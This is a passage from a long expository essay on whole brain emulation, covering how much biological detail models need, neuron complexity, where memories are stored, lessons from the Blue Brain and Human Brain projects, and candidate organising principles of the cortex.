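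The usual level 4 model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each incoming spike raises or lowers its voltage, and the effect then fades. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, about 37 per cent of the effect is left after 20 milliseconds and less than 1 per cent after 100. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. The model leaves out the neuron's shape, so it makes no difference where on a dendrite a signal arrives. Level 5 adds the shape with a compartment model, which divides the neuron into small pieces, often thousands, and calculates the voltage in each from the local ion channels and the current flowing in from neighbouring pieces.

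Finer models need less theory and more computing, and they also need a different kind of data. A coarse model needs a small amount of very complex information, such as the content of mental processes, while a model at level 10 needs enormous quantities of simple information, namely the types and positions of molecules. More detail also makes a model harder to fit to measurements. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that the time this takes rises drastically with the number of interacting variables. Even within level 5, they find no well-established rule for how many compartments are enough. The error grows gradually as researchers merge compartments, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

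An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus that whole brain emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suggested that parts of an early emulation might need levels 8 to 9. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would need a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> such blocks. At one byte per block, the raw scan would take up about 1/250,000 of the 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> bytes needed for a molecule-by-molecule description.

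The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap names only 13 outside participants, including the economist Robin Hanson, and gives no count of votes. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than most to think that a manageable level of detail will be enough. And the range the participants chose is wide. Level 4 needs a wiring diagram with synaptic strengths and some facts about how each cell fires, whereas level 6 needs the chemical contents of every compartment of every cell. The roadmap used the consensus to decide which models to concentrate on, and the poll can justify little more than that.

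### How complicated one neuron is

The choice between levels 4 and 5 depends largely on how much a single neuron does. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured this by finding how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate one neuron. Such a network has layers of simple units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on a result. Training adjusts the weights.

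Researchers began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which an artificial neural network with a single hidden unit imitated almost perfectly. They then tried to imitate a detailed compartment model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites. They fed the model random spikes, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. From the same spikes, the network had to predict the cell's voltage in each millisecond and whether it would fire. A good fit required seven layers of 128 units each, and this network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. The peer-reviewed version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, estimates that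 imitating one cortical neuron takes around 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons".

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels at synapses that open fully only if a chemical signal arrives while the membrane's voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of nearby synapses on the same branch, and lasts tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the target, one hidden layer of 128 units fitted it just as well. A single hidden unit still could not fit it, so other features of the cell matter too.

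The result shows that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a poor stand-in for this cell at millisecond precision, but not that an emulation needs 900 units for every neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound, because a smaller network of another design might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller design, a model neuron with several slowly fading internal memories and a small network to combine its inputs. This model matched the same target with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the original network, and a version that first summed inputs along each dendritic branch needed only about 8,000. Accurate predictions still required a highly nonlinear way of combining inputs and 10 to 20 memory states, whereas a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only one, its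 voltage.

This is fairly good news for emulation. A human neuron has roughly 1,000 synapses on average, so 20 more numbers per neuron would add little to what a model has to store. The trained substitutes also run much faster than the models they replace. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports that neural networks simulated 50 detailed neurons more than a thousand times faster than conventional software, and predicts that they would simulate 5,000 neurons about 100,000 times faster. An emulation might therefore get the benefit of level 5 while using computing resources closer to those of level 4. Researchers would still need accurate level 5 models of many cell types to train the substitutes, and those models depend on laboratory measurements.

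A substitute can also score well while missing something important. The cell in these studies fires about once a second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contain no spike. Beniaguev and colleagues set their network to raise a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of those empty milliseconds, which amounts to about two false alarms a second for a neuron that fires once. Some of these are real spikes that the network predicted slightly early or late, which would often be harmless.

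Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found a more worrying example in a model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They gave the model the inputs the cell might receive while an animal moved around a circular track. A simple two-layer description explained 96 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage, but its errors were concentrated on small bumps that come from spikes within the dendrites. These bumps had a disproportionate influence on when the cell fired, and the scoring method used in earlier studies couldn't detect the difference they made. An emulation that ignored them would have nearly the right voltage almost all the time but would still send some spikes at the wrong moment.

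Dendrites may also let one neuron perform a computation that would otherwise take several. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite that responds to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can't do this, because if either input alone takes it over the threshold, both together will too. According to the same review, models of human pyramidal cells can produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in their dendrites at once, compared with 14 in models of the equivalent rat cells. A human emulation might therefore need more detailed neuron models than a rodent one.

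How much of this complexity a model needs depends on how precisely it has to predict a neuron's output. *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that Poirazi and Mel (2003) described a pyramidal cell with just two layers of simple units, and contrasts the 2021 study with earlier work that aimed to predict only a cell's average firing rate. Nobody yet knows how much of a neuron's capacity a living brain uses. The neurons being modelled in these experiments were themselves computer simulations, and most received artificial inputs. Simple neurons can also do better as a group than individually. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) mentions a model of a whole fly brain, built from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, that partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour. But feeding is an instinct, so the result reveals little about how much detail is needed to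 preserve what an individual has learned.

### Neuromodulators, gap junctions, glia and changing synapses

A network of spiking neurons with fixed connections leaves out several biological details that might matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the importance of these details is poorly understood.

Neuromodulators can make the same wiring behave differently from one hour to the next. As an example, Linssen and Koene cite a common gene variant that researchers have associated with better working memory. The gene codes for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. Associations between single genes and mental abilities have often failed to replicate, but the effects of drugs that act on dopamine leave little doubt that dopamine affects thinking and movement. If a model needed only the concentration of each neuromodulator in each region, including neuromodulators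 would take little extra computing. Finding out which receptors each neuron has is harder, because the usual electron microscope scan doesn't show them.

Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons directly, so that current flows between them without a chemical messenger. This current is also simple to calculate. If the two cells have voltages V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub>, it is g(V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>), where g measures how easily the junction conducts. A model without gap junctions would lack some of the brain's connections, and adding them requires knowing the location and g of each one.

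Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of them wrap axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. A model could represent myelin's effect as a fixed delay on each connection and leave out the glia. However, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list changes in myelin among the possible mechanisms of long-term memory. If the brain does store information this way, fixed delays would not be enough, and the model would need a rule for how experience changes them.

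The case for including changing synapses is the strongest of the four. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave normally for a few seconds, but it couldn't form lasting memories in the usual way, so it would fail the roadmap's requirement for the full learning capacity of the species. The finer levels are also most likely to matter for synaptic change. Linssen and Koene explain that activity in a neuron switches genes on and off, and that the effects include growing new synapses and eliminating unused ones. Fiala probably had such processes in mind when he suggested that a full account of a neuron's contribution would need level 6 or finer. A coarser model would need a short rule that predicts how a synapse will change without representing the underlying chemistry. Finding such a rule, like finding a neuron's receptors or gap junctions, requires experiments, and a faster computer would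 help mainly with analysing the results.

### Where neuroscientists think memories are

The crucial details for copying a particular person are the ones that store long-term memories. When surgeons cool a patient's body and stop the circulation for certain operations, the patient can temporarily lose electrical activity throughout the brain and still keep their memories. Blocking the production of new proteins around the time of learning disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later doesn't affect recall. Both findings suggest that long-term memories are stored in stable structures, so a scan wouldn't need to capture the brain's activity at the moment of scanning.

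Most researchers think that synapses store long-term memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. To measure how much researchers agree, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They included 33 experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 people listed in the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

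About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Yet only 45.6 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, even one that included its biomolecules, while 32.1 per cent disagreed. Many thought this would also require recordings of changing activity or information about the animal's experiences. When asked about physical scale, a majority ruled out atomic-level features of biomolecules, but a majority also thought that a scan would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The answers about scale are compatible with the first one, because the strength of a synapse depends on molecules such as receptors, but they suggest that a wiring diagram alone would not be enough.

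Survey respondents then considered brains preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. This stops all activity but should keep the brain's structure and most of its molecules in place. Assuming the procedure had worked perfectly, respondents gave a median probability of 41 per cent that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

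The median estimate of the chance that an emulation would reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40 per cent if researchers had the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species. It rose to 62 per cent if they also had detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells before preservation. The gap suggests that many neuroscientists don't expect a brain's structure to reveal everything about how its particular cells behave. If they are right, even a perfect scan of a dead brain would miss details that an accurate copy needs, and no amount of computing power could guarantee recovering them.

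Respondents also forecast when the first whole brain emulation of each species would exist.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The figures are medians, and the later ones are coarse because the survey offered no dates between 2095 and 2125 or between 2150 and 2200. Only 12.1 per cent of the engram experts and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded, so people with an interest in the subject may be overrepresented, though the invitation email reduced this risk by not mentioning brain preservation or emulation. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. On decoding memories, the engram experts' median was 30 per cent and the conference group's was 50, but with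 so few experts the difference could be due to chance. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists disagree about which details matter, but much weaker evidence about who is right, since nobody has yet read a specific memory from a preserved brain.

### Testing one detail at a time

Zanichelli and colleagues treat how much detail is needed as a strictly empirical question, and they propose starting with animals small enough to measure thoroughly. Researchers would map the wiring and molecules of an individual worm, fish larva or fly and record activity from the same animal. They could then build a detailed model, remove one kind of detail, such as gap junctions, and see whether its predictions got worse. They could also start with a simple model and add one kind of detail at a time.

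After removing gap junctions from a model, researchers should refit the remaining parameters before comparing it with the full model. Otherwise, they will mistake a badly tuned model for one that lacks something essential. But the refitted model might use stronger chemical synapses to make up for the missing junctions on familiar data and still fail elsewhere. Researchers should therefore test both models on situations not used in the fitting, such as the animal's response when an experimenter silences a particular neuron. They should also measure how much the real animal's responses vary when they repeat the same experiment. A detail that improves predictions by less than this natural variation is a candidate for leaving out, unless its effects build up over time, as they could in a synapse.

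Details may also matter only in combination. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes a version of this experiment in artificial networks. It uses the model neuron that Spieler and colleagues designed, and varies the number of memories inside each neuron separately from the number of neurons and how they connect to the input. As the title indicates, the value of a wiring pattern depends on how complex the neurons are. Removing details from a brain model one by one could therefore give misleading results. Faster computers would help directly here, because ten kinds of detail give 1,024 combinations, each of which must be fitted and tested separately.

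Emulating a small animal wouldn't settle how much detail a human brain emulation needs. Most of a roundworm's neurons don't fire spikes, and none has dendrites like those of a human pyramidal cell, so a worm model that worked well with simple model neurons wouldn't show whether they are adequate for cortical neurons. Researchers would have to repeat the test in a mammal's cortex, where they can record from only a small share of the cells at once.

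## Whether the brain's organising principles must be understood first

Removing details from a brain model one at a time can show which parts the model needs, but not what the parts accomplish together. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that researchers can build an emulation without knowing this, and call the assumption "non-organicism". They separately list "component tractability", the assumption that researchers can understand the parts well enough to simulate them accurately.

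Both assumptions depend on a distinction between how a piece of cortex is organised and why it is organised that way. A model's update rules have to describe how the tissue responds to signals, but they need not describe what the tissue contributes to seeing or remembering.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that builders will, in practice, need a broad understanding of many low-level processes. Builders also need some knowledge of function to choose which data to collect and to test the result. Suppose an emulated hippocampus settles into a steady rhythm. The rhythm could be normal, or it could come from an error in the strength of one type of synapse. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what a hippocampus does when an animal sleeps or explores.

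### What the author of a console emulator has to know

Software emulators illustrate this division of knowledge. One example is a program that runs games written for the Atari Video Computer System, a console from 1977, on a modern computer. Its author doesn't need to know what determines when an alien fires in Space Invaders, but must know exactly how each of the console processor's instructions changes the stored numbers and how many clock ticks it takes. Timing matters because the console didn't have enough memory to store a whole picture, so each game had to produce the image line by line while the television drew it. An emulator that took one tick too long over a common instruction would scramble the picture, even if it carried out the game's logic perfectly.

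Someone writing an emulator of a computer can ignore the voltages inside the processor, because its engineers designed it so that only the ones and zeros matter. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this depends on what the emulator has to reproduce. Getting the result of a calculation right may not require following the original machine's steps, whereas reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed simulation of the electronics. Nobody designed the brain, so no manual lists its instructions or guarantees that lower-level details don't matter. Neuroscientists have to find these things out by experiment, even if an emulation's builders don't ask what the brain's activity is for.

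### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the same console's processor to ask how well complete data about a machine can explain how it works. The Visual6502 group had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the wiring partly with software and partly by hand, much as researchers map a connectome. They recorded every connection among the processor's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A simulation built from this wiring calculates the voltage on every wire and can start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

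Jonas and Kording then analysed the simulated chip with standard methods from neuroscience. One method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do, so they disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games used. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

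The other methods were similarly misleading:

- **Tuning curves.** Neuroscientists often look for the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most. Some transistors switched most often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- **Rhythms.** The average activity of each region of the chip had oscillations that resembled brain waves. They were by-products of the computation.
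- **Granger causality.** This statistical method checks whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** This method summarises the activity of thousands of parts with a few underlying signals. It picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the processor uses them.

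None of this produced the explanation taught in an introductory computer science course, that the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes some stored numbers.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. In some respects the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. But their test was harsh in other ways. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so all the data came from the games starting up. A team that could run its own short programs on the chip, such as one that only added numbers, might have found the adding circuit. The study is therefore good evidence that complete data and standard analysis don't automatically produce understanding, but much weaker evidence that understanding is out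 of reach.

The study is fairly encouraging for copying a brain, because a simulation built from the chip's wiring diagram ran the games even though the analyses couldn't explain how the chip worked. However, the simulation's builders already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Researchers don't have the equivalent knowledge for each neuron in a brain, and a connectome doesn't provide it. The results are also discouraging for rebuilding a brain from its principles, because researchers had every measurement they could want and still didn't find the chip's principles.

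The study also gives a small example of where faster computers would help. An ordinary Atari emulator, written by someone who understands the processor's instructions, runs Pitfall at full speed on a home computer. The transistor-level simulation needs far more computation for the same game and can't run it at full speed. Someone who had only the wiring diagram and the rule for transistors could use a faster machine to make up for not understanding the instructions.

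### The "complexity brake"

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that computing power could not make up for missing science. Their essay in MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near", responded to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence around 2045. According to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they thought running existing software faster would not be enough, and that better software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

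They expected this understanding to come slowly. *Existential risk from AI* explains their term "complexity brake": as researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. Discoveries also come irregularly, so steady hardware progress is a poor guide to when they will arrive.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen and Greaves that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already considered this. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they held that even a good scan would be useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough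 to simulate its flight, because "we also need to know how everything functions together".

This example mixes knowledge of a system's parts with understanding of the whole. Besides an anatomical diagram, a simulation of a bird's flight would need the stiffness of the feathers, the force of each muscle, the signals that control the muscles, and the equations for moving air. Those are all facts about parts and local interactions. A programmer who had them wouldn't need a theory of lift, because the airflow calculation would produce the lift. So the example supports the need for component tractability, which Sandberg and Bostrom accept, but it doesn't show that anyone must understand the whole system.

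The example is weaker still for someone who wants to fly but doesn't need to copy a bird. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping, to argue that the brain's complexity doesn't imply that comparable machines must be far away. AI Impacts notes that Allen and Greaves's brake is a claim about rates of progress, and that they don't give enough evidence to judge it. Neuroscience could well be slowing down as it gets harder, but they don't measure this.

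### Kurzweil's reply about the genome

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* that there was much less to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed. The instructions for growing a brain are in the genome, which has about 800 million bytes of information. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that compression would reduce this to about 50 million bytes, because so much of the genome repeats. Kurzweil reasoned that the brain must reuse its designs, because a separate design for every circuit would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. He suggested that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern recognisers.

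He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He hoped that studies of neurons and their connections would reveal methods that engineers could use in AI. He and Allen therefore agreed that rebuilding the brain required some understanding of it, but they disagreed about how much there was to learn.

Kurzweil's argument puts a limit on how much information the genome can contribute to the brain's design, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to work out. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so about 160 bytes are enough to specify a chain of 300. Yet biologists took roughly half a century to develop a program that could reliably predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. The biologist PZ Myers made a similar point about brains in a post on Gizmodo, where he described the genome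 as a set of molecular tools with conditional logic attached. He said that the brain develops through interactions between cells, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Kurzweil agrees that nobody can read the brain's design directly from the genome. We therefore can't infer from the genome's size how long it will take to discover the brain's principles.

It also doesn't show that the brain's circuits are all alike. Identical twins start with almost the same genome but end up with different wiring, because chance and experience affect how a brain grows. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but says that each pyramidal neuron is unique and that the differences matter. Even a generic human brain would need such variation, and an emulation of Kurzweil would need the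 specific differences found in his brain.

Kurzweil's own figures support Myers on this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he puts the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes and estimates that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more, or about 23 trillion bytes. None of that can come from the genome. A rebuilt brain might acquire most of it through growth and learning, but copying a particular person would require measuring it.

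### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large projects tried to assemble a brain from its parts before anyone had a theory of how the whole brain works. The Blue Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, began in Switzerland in 2005 in collaboration with IBM. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, it was founded on the idea that researchers could model a whole brain without first understanding everything about it. Its first target was a rodent's neocortical column, a cylinder of cortex about a millimetre across with tens of thousands of neurons.

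*A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* describes an earlier model with 3,560 multicompartment neurons that reproduced some sleep rhythms and epilepsy-like bursts, but not other kinds of network behaviour. The model lacked many cell types and structural details, and its synapses did not change. Its builders hoped that more detailed models would do better. They may have been right, but this reasoning can justify adding detail indefinitely, since a model's failure can always be blamed on whatever it leaves out. Researchers also need a test that could show that something other than detail is missing.

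In 2015, Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of a small piece of cortex from a young rat. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* gives the size of each reconstructed microcircuit as about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. Markram's team studied a sample of neurons, sorted them into types, and placed digital versions in a virtual block of tissue. They inferred the wiring from rules about where the branches came close together and how many synapses neurons typically form, rather than from a scan. They ended up with fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 960 million possible one-way connections.

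In a 2017 abstract in *26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS\*2017)*, researchers from the project described this as using sparse data to reconstruct dense maps of circuits and predict new experimental findings. The simulated tissue reproduced several laboratory results without further tuning. It also switched sharply between synchronised and irregular firing as conditions such as the calcium level changed, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

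This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that large-scale activity can emerge from a model of the parts. It's less informative about copying a brain, because the wiring was a statistical guess, not a particular rat's. The tissue also had no body and no task, so researchers could compare its electrical activity with recordings but couldn't tell whether it would help a rat feel anything with its whiskers. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reports that Blue Brain's larger partial rat models reached 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of a rat's brain on his figures. Models of this size also have to assume much of their wiring, because the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged is only about a cubic millimetre.

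The work has continued with a two-part study of a model of rat cortex, which the journal *eLife* published in January 2026. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) covers the anatomy, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers the physiology and simulated experiments.

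The Human Brain Project was a much larger attempt. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* quotes a 2009 talk in which Markram described his mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". The European Union chose the project for long-term funding in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from *Nature*, Markram said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU.

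In 2014, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention. The cut removed much of the research from which the modellers might have learned what their simulations were supposed to do. Eighteen laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting against the project's management and scientific direction. Markram says there was a dispute over funding for different parts of the project. An independent committee recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee.

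The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain, but it produced three-dimensional maps of around 200 brain regions and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. It also led to a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals, which tests whether a model based on a patient's own brain scans can help to find where epileptic seizures begin. Such models track the average activity of whole regions, so one of the project's most practical results came from the coarse end of the roadmap's range.

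Critics thought a project of this size should have taught them more about how the brain works. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the protest letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. David Hansel, a neuroscientist outside the project, complained that it had no list of reasonable questions to answer. But John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative in the United States, defended gathering data without a specific hypothesis when the steps towards a goal are uncertain.

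Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) are much more favourable in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. They count over 3,000 publications and credit the project with major advances in brain atlases, simulation and brain-inspired computing. They also praise EBRAINS, its online collection of data and tools. But they describe the project's specific objective as building a research infrastructure, which is far easier to achieve than the simulation Markram had promised. They wrote the assessment for the European Commission, which had funded the project and so had an interest in a favourable verdict.

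Neither project could properly test whether emulation can succeed without an understanding of the whole brain, because neither had the accurate database of parts that such a test requires. Their supercomputers could fill the gaps only with rules and estimates, the "assumption and guesswork" that Furber and Temple had expected. Allen and Greaves could blame the disappointing results on the lack of a theory, and Sandberg and Bostrom on the lack of data. The projects do show that large amounts of data and computing don't reliably produce organising principles as a by-product.

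### Three candidate principles

One proposed principle is that the cortex repeats a single computation many times. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, traces a version of this idea to the neuroscientist Otto Creutzfeldt. In this version, every area of cortex is the same kind of filter, and areas do different jobs because they have different connections. Kurzweil's billion pattern recognisers are another version.

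Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a single cortical computation. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that area developed responses to visual features. But this could mean only that cortical tissue is adaptable. Neurons within one area also differ a great deal in type and response, and Jonas and Kording warn that the apparent division of the brain into uniform modules may be an illusion. Supporters of a single cortical computation have not yet agreed on what it is.

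Predictive coding is one suggestion. Each area of the cortex guesses the causes of the signals it receives, predicts what those signals should be, and passes on only the error in its prediction. In a simple version, x is the incoming signal, r is the area's guess, and W is the set of connection strengths that turn the guess into a prediction:

e = x − Wr

The area then changes its guess to reduce the error e:

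Δr = ηW<sup>T</sup>e

Here η sets the size of each step, and W<sup>T</sup> applies the same connections in reverse. Suppose a single signal has strength 10, W is 2 and the guess is 3. The prediction is 6 and the error is 4. If η is 0.1, the guess rises by 0.8 to 3.8, which reduces the error to 2.4. Repeating this moves the guess towards 5, where there's no error to pass on. The connections can learn by a similar rule, each changing according to the error at one end and the guess at the other.

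In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard showed that a network of this kind, trained on photographs of natural scenes, develops units that respond less when a line extends beyond the small patch of the image they cover. Many neurons in the visual cortex do the same. The Human Brain Project produced a model that learns to recognise objects by reducing prediction errors locally, and Pipa and colleagues list it among the project's resources.

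The evidence from brains is harder to interpret. Neurons often respond more strongly to surprising events, as predictive coding implies, but they also respond less to anything that repeats because they adapt to it. Either effect could explain a stronger response to an unexpected sound after a series of identical ones. Predictive coding remains an influential hypothesis, but researchers are still looking for decisive evidence that the cortex has separate neurons for predictions and prediction errors.

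The best-supported candidate is narrower and comes from AI. In the 1980s, researchers developed a method for programs to learn from rewards that arrive late. The program estimates the value V of each situation s, meaning how much future reward it expects. After each step, it calculates how much better or worse things went than it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this equation, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys behaves much like δ. The neurons fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the burst comes when the light appears. If the juice then fails to arrive, the neurons briefly stop firing at the moment it was due.

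Some researchers now argue that a different learning rule fits the dopamine data better, and dopamine neurons also respond to movement and novelty. Even so, the dopamine research is an example of how someone might discover an organising principle. It required a mathematical idea and careful recordings from a few neurons, but hardly any computing power. The principle falls far short of a design for a brain, because it does not explain how the brain recognises what situation it is in.

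Jonas and Kording argue that guessing principles and testing them is generally difficult because the number of possible models is enormous and the data from past experiments are limited. If the brain is simple enough, this process may eventually find the right model, but otherwise it might never converge.

### Whether faster computers can find the principles

Computers might be able to do some of the guessing. Artificial neural networks already show that a machine can acquire abilities nobody knows how to program. A large language model, for example, learns without being given a theory of language or thought. It starts with random connection strengths and repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. After each attempt, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it.

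Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Schons judges that language models have surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, and their developers did not first develop a deep science of cognition. Whether or not a singularity is coming, this counts heavily against that part of Allen and Greaves's argument. Moravec's view, that AI improves roughly as fast as the computers available to researchers, looks much stronger than it did in 2011.

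An artificial neural network can match a brain's performance without sharing its principles. In backpropagation, the change to each connection depends on the strengths of later connections, and neuroscientists don't know how a synapse could get this information. Some have shown that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation using only signals available at each connection. If brains use predictive coding, their learning is more like backpropagation than it appears. The result is a reason to test whether they use it, but not evidence that they do.

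The evidence of a resemblance is better in vision. In the 2010s, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs could predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than earlier models, even though most of the training involved no brain data. Perhaps any system that learns to recognise objects well has to develop some of the same intermediate steps. However, networks with quite different designs can predict the responses about equally well, so a good match doesn't reveal which design the brain uses.

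A more direct method is to have a computer search through possible rules for how synapses change and keep those that fit recordings from real brains. Faster machines could search more rules, but researchers would still have to score the rules against experiments on living tissue. A language model's predictions, by contrast, can be scored against trillions of words that people have already written.

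In an ideal case, each experiment would rule out half the remaining candidate rules, so 20 experiments could reduce a million rules to one, and 30 could do the same for a billion. Real experiments are noisy, and most plausible rules make nearly the same predictions in most situations, so the actual number of experiments would be much larger. A fast computer could reduce that number by finding the situations in which the surviving rules' predictions differ most. Someone would still have to do the experiments, and the correct rule might not be among the candidates.

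Copying a brain may not require a rule that anyone can understand. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had measured. It makes accurate predictions without providing a short theory of why proteins fold as they do. An emulation could likewise use a learned rule for synapses, provided that the rule kept working in situations unlike those in the training data.

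A trained network that no one understands is only a partial success in rebuilding a brain from its principles. It may work, but it gives researchers a second system to explain. Jonas and Kording observed in 2017 that artificial networks more complex than image classifiers were still completely opaque. Such a network is at least easier to study than a brain, since researchers can record every unit, repeat an experiment exactly and remove any connection. They could do the same with the Atari's processor, but the standard methods still failed to explain it.

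## Computing power needed to run an emulation, and what machines supply

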